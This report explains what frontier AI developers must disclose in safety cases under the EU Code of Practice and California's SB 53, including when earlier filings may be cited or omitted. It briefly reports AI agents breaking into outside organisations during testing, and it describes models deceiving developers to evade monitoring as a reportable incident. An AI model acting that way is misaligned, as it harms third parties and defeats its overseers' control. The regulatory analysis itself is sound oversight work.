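# What frontier AI developers must disclose to regulators in safety cases, and when information already supplied may be left out

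## What a safety case is and what it means for a disclosure to be complete

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Firms in nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals write them, and a regulator must approve the case before it licenses the firm to build or run the facility. Researchers, governments and AI companies have more recently proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, the developer would write a safety case and a reviewer would check it.

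A reviewer who has only the safety case depends on the developer for nearly everything in it, because the developer ran the tests, knows which ones went badly, and chooses which to report. A regulator may already have some of the same facts from an incident report or the safety case for a previous model. Someone therefore has to decide how complete the safety case must be, and whether the developer may leave out, or just refer to, information the regulator already has.

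*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces safety cases to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where firms once assured safety by following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave firms little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Some critics of safety cases complain that they can create false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

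### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrate these parts by sketching a case for an imaginary model.

The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), anyone with a free account can use it through a programming interface, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer also allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tooling after release, and for further training that uses roughly a tenth of the original computation. Once the model improves beyond these allowances, the developer must write a new safety case.

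The objectives are the safety requirements that the developer sets out to meet. The sketch has one objective, that the model must not pose unacceptable risk. It defines unacceptable risk as a chance of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Such a figure serves as an acceptance criterion, the level of risk at or below which a developer or regulator counts a system as safe enough. No test can directly observe a rate that low, so the safety case depends heavily on how the developer estimates the risk from test results.

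The arguments supply that link. They consist of a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objectives hold, and they include the developer's confidence in each claim. In the sketch, the developer makes an "inability argument" that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. To support this, the developer lists dangerous capabilities, sets a red line for each, and argues that the model crosses none of them.

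The evidence is the material that supports the claims. Here it includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, the results of asking experts where to set red lines, an evaluation report with the test script, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults), and a forecast of what later enhancements could add. Buhl and colleagues offer all this as an illustration and do not claim that a case with this structure would be sound.

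Other definitions are similar. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK AI Safety Institute's definition requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. Anthropic adopted that definition for some of its own safety case sketches and warned that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

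The reviewer of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer shows otherwise, so missing evidence counts against the developer, at least when the reviewer can see that it is missing. A reviewer can see that a claim has no test behind it, but can't tell from the case that the developer ran six tests and reported only the five that went well.

### Frameworks, system cards and filings

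Developers produce several other documents that a newcomer could mistake for safety cases. One is a safety framework, which is a developer's standing policy for assessing and reducing severe risks across all its models, whereas a safety case concerns a single system. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act. When publishing it in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

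A developer can base a safety case on its framework by arguing that a model stays below every danger threshold in it. Buhl and colleagues think the developer must also justify the framework and explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way. This kind of safety case therefore relies on an earlier, separate document, which the regulator may already hold.

A developer publishes a system card alongside a model to describe it and report test results. A system card can be long, honest and useful without arguing that the results show the model is safe enough, but a safety case must make that argument.

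A filing is any document that a developer gives a regulator, regardless of its contents. It can be a report, a notification or an answer to a request. Most filings are not safety cases, and a safety case does not count as a filing if only the company's leadership receives it.

### Where safety cases stand in late 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal the paper calls an "aspirational north star". The paper acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, given the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

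OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practice and how to investigate incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, keep transcripts of agents' actions in write-once storage, and run live monitoring that can pause a training run before it does harm. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, read the safety case, and that each can veto the run.

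The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, picks out further items, including dissents, public disclosure after an incident, and an item called "residual risk completeness". thezvi calls the full version a good aspirational list but doubts that a developer who did everything on it would have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The dissents and the write-once transcripts are probably the most interesting items for disclosure. A dissent shows the person who decides the evidence against the conclusion, and the transcripts let an investigator check afterwards what the developer left out. But the proposal is mainly about what the company's own executives, who hold the veto, should see, and a regulator might need something different.

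OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external release. Much of the evidence at one stage will also bear on the next, so even within one company, the people who write safety cases will soon have to decide what to repeat.

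No AI law in force appears to require a safety case by name. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* noted in October that Congress had yet to pass an AI law. The closest filing is probably the Model Report, which signatories of the EU Code of Practice give the European Commission's AI Office for a model with systemic risk. The transparency report that California and New York law require before a developer deploys a frontier model is less similar because it is written for the public.

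At the start of December, a general duty to prove safety before passing a capability limit was still only a proposal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. Their text does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

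### Materiality, completeness and location

People arguing about disclosure often confuse three questions: which facts the developer must disclose, whether the account is complete, and where a given fact may appear.

Materiality concerns which facts the developer must disclose. A fact is material if it is important enough to bear on the decision of the person the disclosure is for, though the exact test differs by field. The same fact can therefore be material for one purpose and not for another. Buhl and colleagues describe several ways a regulator might use safety cases. It might collect them only to learn how developers work and to write better standards, use them to judge whether a developer has managed its risks well enough, or go back to them later to decide whether a developer was negligent in deploying a model. A failed experiment with a new safeguard could matter a lot to an official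 drafting standards but hardly at all to one ruling on a pending release.

A disclosure is complete when it contains every material fact, including those that count against the conclusion. Length is a poor guide to completeness, since a long filing can still leave out the one bad result. People who disagree about which facts are material will also disagree about whether a filing is complete.

Location concerns where a fact may appear: in the safety case, in another filing that the case cites, or nowhere in the current submission. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can carry out a cyberattack, and the model crosses a red line in one of forty runs. Two officials can agree that the result is material and that the regulator must have it, but disagree about whether it is enough for the result to appear on page 212 of an appendix filed last spring.

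### Facts the regulator already has

Suppose the developer reported that run to the regulator in March and files a safety case for an updated version of the model in September. The developer can treat the March result in four ways.

| Treatment | What the September case contains | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The full result, as in March | Read the case |
| Summarise and cite | A sentence or two giving the result, with an exact reference to the March filing | Read the summary, and open the March filing to check it |
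| Only cite | An exact reference to the March filing, without the result | Open the March filing to learn the result |
| Omit | Nothing | Remember the March filing, or find it unprompted |

Citing in this sense means incorporation by reference, in which the developer makes the earlier filing part of the new one by identifying it exactly. A phrase like "as previously reported" would not be enough, because the reviewer could not tell which report or version the developer meant. A developer that omits the result altogether would usually argue that it is cumulative information, meaning that it adds nothing of substance to what the recipient already has.

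The March result may also be out of date. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a developer writes a new case once the model has outgrown its buffers, so the filings in a series describe slightly different systems. One failure in forty may be accurate for the March model and badly out of date for the September one. When a developer cites the old result, the reviewer at least learns that it bears on the new decision and can ask whether anyone has rerun the test. Without the citation, the reviewer has nothing to prompt that question. But if a full safety case takes hundreds of pages, repeating everything in every version will make the new facts hard to find.

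### Pure omissions and half-truths

A pure omission leaves out a fact without making anything the developer did say misleading. For example, a developer might file a report on its model's skill at biology without mentioning that a fault switched off its misuse monitoring for two days in April. Leaving out the fault does not make the biology results any less informative.

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because the speaker leaves out a qualifying fact. For example, a developer would be telling a half-truth if it wrote that the model failed all forty biology tasks but left out that the model passed nine of them when testers gave it the web search tool that every customer will have.

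Pure omissions are harder to distinguish from half-truths in a safety case than in most documents. A safety case ends with the claim that the system is safe enough, and almost any serious fact against that claim qualifies it. Leaving the monitoring fault out of a report on biology is a pure omission, but leaving it out of a safety case for the whole deployment arguably makes the claim of safety a half-truth.

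A developer or assessor can also leave something out and say so. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as complementing its safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms published by one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If it does, readers can tell roughly how much the redactions matter without seeing the redacted facts.

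### Four views

Older regulated fields have settled these questions in different ways. In safety engineering, the leading view is that a safety case must be complete in itself, so that a reviewer can judge the argument from that document alone. Another view, developed furthest in securities law, is that a company must disclose only material facts, the ones that would matter to an investor's decision. Drug regulators expect an applicant to file everything relevant, favourable or not, but allow it to cite earlier filings instead of repeating them. In insurance and in parts of chemicals regulation and patent law, an applicant may leave out what the other side already knows.

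## What the European Union requires in a Model Report

A developer that has signed the EU Code of Practice must give the AI Office a Model Report when it places a model with systemic risk on the European market. The Code is voluntary, but it sets out one way to meet legally binding duties under the AI Act. Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale risks specific to capabilities at or beyond the current frontier.

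Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta is not on the list.

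The rules for Model Reports are in the Code's safety and security chapter. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs wrote that they had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore find that a developer had breached Article 55 even if it accepted that the Model Report contained everything on the Code's list.

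### The justification for going ahead

Measure 7.2, one of several under Commitment 7 of the chapter, is the part of the Model Report closest to a safety case. The signatory must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed. The margin must account for factors such as improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, and users getting around the safeguards.

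The signatory must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its argument about cyberattacks assumes that nobody connects the model to a certain kind of hacking tool. If someone later does, the developer and the AI Office can see which part of the argument has failed. The signatory also describes how it decided to proceed and whether external actors, such as outside evaluators or governments, influenced the decision.

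Each signatory writes its own criteria for whether a risk is "acceptable" and keeps them in its safety framework. For the main risks, these criteria are measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The AI Office therefore also needs the framework, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, to check the justification.

Measure 7.1 covers the description of the model, including how the developer trained it, how people use it and which versions are available. It also covers the model specification, which describes how the developer intends the model to behave. The specification must include the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank them when they conflict, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the developer gives the model before a user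 types anything).

The measure does not set how detailed a specification must be, but the signatories have agreed to read every measure in light of the chapter's purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Suppose a specification lists "chemical weapons" as a topic for refusal without further detail. If the model then explains how a nerve agent affects the body, the AI Office can't tell whether a safeguard failed or the developer meant to allow the answer. Such a specification is probably too vague to serve the chapter's purpose, even if it has an entry under every heading.

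### The evidence

Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and to explain how it ran each evaluation, what the tasks were and how it scored them. The signatory must also describe the prompting, tools and further training it used to get the best performance out of the model. Where possible, it must compare the scores with those of humans and of other versions of the model.

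A signatory that ran six relevant tests and reported only the five that went well would breach this measure. But the signatory first decides which tests are relevant, and the AI Office won't see those it judged irrelevant. Measure 7.3 partly makes up for this by requiring the signatory to describe the access and resources it gave internal and external testers. A reader who learns that testers had two days with the model can be more suspicious of a low score for dangerous capabilities.

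The signatory must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. Random selection prevents the developer from picking flattering examples, but five samples will usually miss a rare failure. If a model crosses a red line in one of forty runs, five random samples have a one-in-eight chance of including that run. In an evaluation with many more runs and the same failure rate, the AI Office would need about 120 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

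Two further provisions deal with rare failures. The signatory must provide any trajectory (the full record of what a model did in a run) that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if it was not in the random sample. The one bad run in forty would almost certainly qualify, but the developer has to recognise its relevance to the risk. The AI Office can also request a sufficiently large number of random samples afterwards, which only helps if the Office has some reason to ask.

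Under the rest of Measure 7.3, the signatory compares the risk when its safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model, and describes the limitations of each safeguard. As an example of a limitation, Samwald and colleagues say that training a model on instances of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to spot. The signatory also outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

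Besides citing an earlier filing, a signatory can leave some information out of the Model Report by keeping it in its own records, as long as it provides the information when the AI Office asks. The report needs only a high-level description of the model's architecture, but Measure 10.1 requires the signatory to have a detailed one ready and to retain it for at least ten years after the model's release. The signatory must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment, but it need not gather those records in one place until the AI Office requests them.

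### Outside reports, updates and delivery

Under Measure 7.4, the signatory must include any available reports from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The outside parties keep control over publication of their findings. A signatory that used no outside evaluator must justify that choice. The confidentiality limit might let a developer withhold an unfavourable report under an agreement it negotiated itself. However, Measure 7.2 would still require the developer to explain whether and how the evaluator's input affected its decision, which makes it hard to conceal the evaluation.

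Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

Signatories must also keep a Model Report current. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the report's justification. Examples include one of the stated failure conditions being met, a material change in what the model can do, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. Flaws found in the original tests can also count. If the signatory is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Otherwise, it must finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time".

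For its most capable models, the signatory also provides an update to the Model Report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model. Each update has a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what the signatory changed and why.

Measure 7.7 requires the signatory to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory may redact only what national security laws require it to redact, so it can't black out a passage as a trade secret. Confidentiality rules in the Act protect the information once the AI Office has it. Measure 7.7 does not require the signatory to wait for a reply before selling the model, whereas a nuclear operator needs its regulator's approval first.

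The signatory may also deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report contains the justification from Measure 7.2 and the wider developments from Measure 7.5, but need not include the test results or the outside reports. People may therefore be using a model for about three weeks before the AI Office receives the evidence behind the safety justification.

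### Citing what the AI Office already has

Under the introduction to Commitment 7, signatories that have already given the AI Office relevant information in other reports or notifications "may reference those reports and/or notifications in their Model Report". The chapter has no other general rule on information the regulator already holds.

The AI Office receives several documents that a signatory might want to cite. One, described by the law firm Taylor Wessing, is the notification that Article 52 of the Act requires when a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. Most of the others come from the Code.

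| Filing | When the AI Office receives it | What a Model Report might take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the signatory confirming it, or confirming an update | The criteria for acceptable risk |
| Article 52 notification | Within two weeks of the model meeting the conditions, or of the developer knowing that it will | The fact that the model meets them |
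| Serious incident report | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; final report within 60 days of resolution | The chain of events, the cause and the response |
| Earlier Model Report | By the time the earlier model goes on the market | Test results and descriptions of safeguards |

The clause permits developers to cite information they have already supplied, but does not mention leaving it out. Each of Measures 7.1 to 7.4 lists what signatories "will provide in the Model Report", and Measure 7.5 obliges them to ensure that the report contains the relevant information. A reference arguably provides the information by making the earlier filing part of the report. A developer may therefore repeat or summarise a March result that still bears on its September model, and can probably just cite it. If the September report does not mention the result at all, it lacks something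 the measures require, even though the AI Office could find the result in its own files.

The clause seems to let signatories replace some repeated information with a reference. On a narrower reading, the reference could only accompany the information, but signatories would hardly need permission to add a reference to a full account. The principle that the level of detail in reporting should be proportionate to the risk concerns how much a signatory writes about a relevant result. A developer might cite it to justify leaving out old facts, but using it to omit a relevant result entirely would be a stretch.

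Samwald and colleagues do not specify how exact a reference must be. A signatory cites "reports" and "notifications", which could mean naming a 300-page document without a page number. It could easily be more precise, since updated frameworks and Model Reports carry version numbers and dates. Citing a long document without a page number fits poorly with the agreement to read the measures according to their purpose, because an official who can't find the result can't use it to assess the risk.

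The clause does not require the cited information to still be accurate. Incident reports show why such a requirement might help. A signatory sends its first report of a serious cyber breach within five days of learning of its model's involvement, often before it understands the cause. It may not provide a root cause analysis until the final report, months later. A Model Report that cites only the first report could therefore be wrong about what happened, even if it accurately reflects what the signatory filed. Measure 7.6 partly addresses this by requiring an updated Model Report to contain updated information based on a full risk assessment. A signatory that still cites an obsolete result in an update would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

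The clause covers only information that the signatory has given to the AI Office, so information held by another authority seems to fall outside it. A test result that a developer shared with a British or American agency would not qualify, nor would an incident report that reached only a national authority within the EU. The AI Office may also learn of a problem from someone other than the developer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on someone else's model. A developer can't treat a whistleblower's report of a failed test as its own earlier filing, because the developer did not provide that information. There is a small exception for outside evaluators, who may tell the AI Office directly about the access and resources they had.

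The chapter is less clear about when developers can rely on public information. It expressly lets signatories use hyperlinks for the model specification, outside reports, and even the Model Report itself. For other items, it mentions only documents already given to the AI Office, so a developer that wants to rely on its published system card for test results would be wise to submit the card first. The summaries of Model Reports that signatories publish under Measure 10.2 would be a poor substitute because they omit commercially sensitive details and anything that could weaken the safeguards.

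### Reusing earlier assessments

A separate rule in the same chapter is easy to confuse with the reference clause. Recital (c) and Measure 1.2 allow a signatory to avoid repeating parts of an earlier risk assessment that are "still appropriate". This rule covers testing and analysis, whereas the reference clause covers what the signatory writes to the AI Office about them.

Suppose a developer tested in March whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, and the September version differs only in running faster. The developer may reasonably decide not to repeat the tests. It must still report the March results if they are relevant to the September model's risks, but the reference clause lets it do so by citing the March report. If the September version had also received further training in biology, the March tests would probably no longer be appropriate, and citing them precisely would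 not remove the need for new tests.

A developer can use both rules at once, so the September report might have nothing on pathogens except a reference to tests of an earlier model. The AI Office would then have to work out for itself whether the old results still apply. The reuse rule at least requires the old assessment to still be appropriate, and a careful signatory would explain why it is in its Measure 7.2 justification. Samwald and colleagues explicitly require a similar explanation when a signatory relies on its model being similarly safe or safer than a reference model, in which case it must justify how both models meet the criteria.

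### Fines for missing information

The Act lets the Commission get information without relying on the Code. Article 91 allows it to request documents and any further information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

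The word "incomplete" covers pure omissions, but in Mondaq's account this wording applies to answers to formal requests. Developers send Model Reports to the AI Office under a voluntary code, without a formal request. A developer that leaves out a bad result might still be in breach of Article 55, for example if the gap shows that it never properly assessed the risk. But the Commission would have a simpler case if it had formally requested the result and received an incomplete answer.

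The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets an explicit standard for a developer's written reply once the Commission has opened proceedings and sent its preliminary findings. The reply must be "correct, complete and not misleading". It must also be succinct, with a limit of 50 pages. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. In practice, this means putting the argument in the main text and the supporting facts in annexes. The regulation does not address whether a developer may answer by citing something it filed earlier.

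The Commission may reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It can generally impose a fine within five years of the conduct. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years, not counting time while a court is considering the case. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can also check the developer's claims directly by demanding access to the model's weights (its parameters) and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

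### What the Commission has asked for since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The powers do not yet cover every model on the market. According to EUbusiness, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. During the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers supply information and discuss their practices with officials. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the first tool of choice, with formal powers available if dialogue is not enough.

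During the dialogues, a developer may show officials a test result in a meeting, or email it to them afterwards, without putting it in anything that looks like a report or notification. On a strict reading of the reference clause, the developer could not then cite the result in a Model Report and would have to write it out.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler may well be closer to the events, as he is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the EU authorities. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries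 of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Mätzler says developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

Mätzler also reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether a developer can be fined for an incomplete answer. For AI systems, as distinct from general-purpose models, Mondaq says a company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer to a simple request, but for an incomplete answer only if the request was made by formal decision. Mondaq draws no such distinction for requests to model developers under Article 91, where incomplete answers appear to be punishable either way, so a developer would be unwise to assume that it can leave things out when answering a "simple" request.

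In October, press reports linked the requests to two incidents from the summer, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during testing. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office sent formal requests after judging those documents insufficient. The Next Web, which published the article, had not independently verified this. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed only that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. These topics match the August requests, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among the original recipients. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* instead reports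 that the requests followed advice from the Act's scientific panel, which met on 9 October.

If the Euronews report is right, the AI Office already had documents from both companies about the incidents and decided that it needed more. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The Code may provide another way to get the same information. A model that has never gone on the market needs no Model Report, but a serious incident involving it can oblige the developer to update the report for a similar model already on the market.

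## What American state laws and pending proposals require

California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier AI, but none requires a filing as full as the Model Report. Developers publish most of what these laws make them disclose, and send the state only short summaries and incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template. California came first with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

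### Who and what SB 53 covers

The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties to disclose risks apply only to large developers.

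The disclosures cover "catastrophic" risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

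The Act uses "material" and "materially" to describe risks, contributions, changes and false statements, but does not define either word. A developer has to decide for itself what is material, at least until a court rules.

### What California developers publish

A large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework describes the developer's approach to ten topics, including setting danger thresholds, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased model weights and managing the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

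A transparency report is due by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Smaller frontier developers need only give their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework.

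SB 53 requires only a summary of the relevant results and sets no minimum level of detail, whereas the Code of Practice requires all of them. If one run in forty crossed a red line, a California developer could summarise the evaluation without listing the runs, but it would have to decide whether a fair summary can leave out that run.

The developer also partly decides when a new transparency report is due. Its framework must explain how the developer determines whether a model has been substantially modified. If a new version doesn't meet the developer's own test, the developer need not publish a new report.

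A developer can comply with the Act by publishing the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card," which suits developers that already publish system cards. This provision governs where the information appears and does not require the larger document to be new. But the summaries must concern the model the developer is deploying, so a link to an earlier model's card would be enough only if the earlier assessments covered the new model.

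Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe each redaction and give the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, so a reader can usually tell that something is missing. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act does not expressly give state officials a right to see the unredacted version, whereas the AI Office receives a Model Report with almost no redactions.

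### What they send the state

California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of filing from developers. One is a summary, sent by large developers, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They send it every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. The summaries provide information that transparency reports may not, because a model used only by the company's own staff is not yet deployed and needs no such report.

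All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In an incident report, the developer need only give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and plainly, and state whether it involved internal use.

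Few events qualify as reportable incidents. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts. The only incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The April fault in misuse monitoring would probably not need reporting if nobody exploited it.

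In California, a developer that learns more after its first incident report "may" file an amended one but is not required to, so the state's record could stay as incomplete or inaccurate as it was on the fifteenth day. The Code of Practice, by contrast, requires a final report that includes the cause.

### False and misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. These prohibitions do not apply to a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so an honest but careless claim could still be a breach.

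Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The same penalty applies to large developers that fail to publish or send a compliant document, fail to report an incident, or don't follow their own frameworks. It does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers them too. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

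Because the ban concerns statements, it covers half-truths more easily than pure omissions. It would cover the biology report that left out the tasks the model passed with web search, but not the one that left out the monitoring fault. A large developer that leaves a whole risk assessment out of its transparency report still breaches the Act, even if nothing in the report is misleading, because the report lacks something the Act requires.

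In a comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This seems right for interviews and blog posts, where a developer gains little legally by volunteering a worry. It is less convincing for transparency reports, since a large developer has to publish its summaries. The good-faith exception should also reassure a company that honestly says it is unsure.

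### Two meanings of "already available"

SB 53 has an exclusion for dangerous information that a model can recite if that information is already publicly available, for example in a library book. It has no exclusion for information that a developer might call "already available" because the state has it on file.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the danger from a model's answer if the public could already find much the same information elsewhere, as long as that other source is not itself a foundation model. A developer therefore can't claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. If a model explains how a nerve agent affects the body, as pharmacology textbooks do, the explanation poses no catastrophic risk under the Act, even if the developer would have preferred the model to refuse.

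The exclusion is harder to apply to a model that collects steps from a dozen obscure papers, puts them in order and corrects a user's mistakes. Each fact may be public, but the finished guidance probably isn't accessible in a substantially similar form. The developer decides this first, and the Act does not require it to publish its reasons. If it wrongly treats the guidance as public, the risk may never appear in its summaries. The exclusion therefore narrows what developers must disclose, whether or not the regulator already knows the information.

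No provision of SB 53 lets a developer leave out a fact about its model because the state already has it, and none sets out how to cite an earlier filing. The Act's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws. Here the word means that the duties add up, nearly the opposite of its meaning in "cumulative information". Sending a document to the AI Office, for example, does not excuse a developer from its duties in California.

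The Act makes some information public and gives some only to the state, which also makes omission hard to justify. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. If a developer left a result out of its transparency report because the Office of Emergency Services already had it, the report's intended readers would never see it. Developers must also report incidents to the office even if someone else, such as a member of the public, has already reported them.

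It is less clear what a developer must send the state when it has already published its assessment of internal risks in a system card. The Act requires the developer to "transmit" a summary of that assessment. Emailing a link with a page number might count, but assuming that officials have read the system card almost certainly would not.

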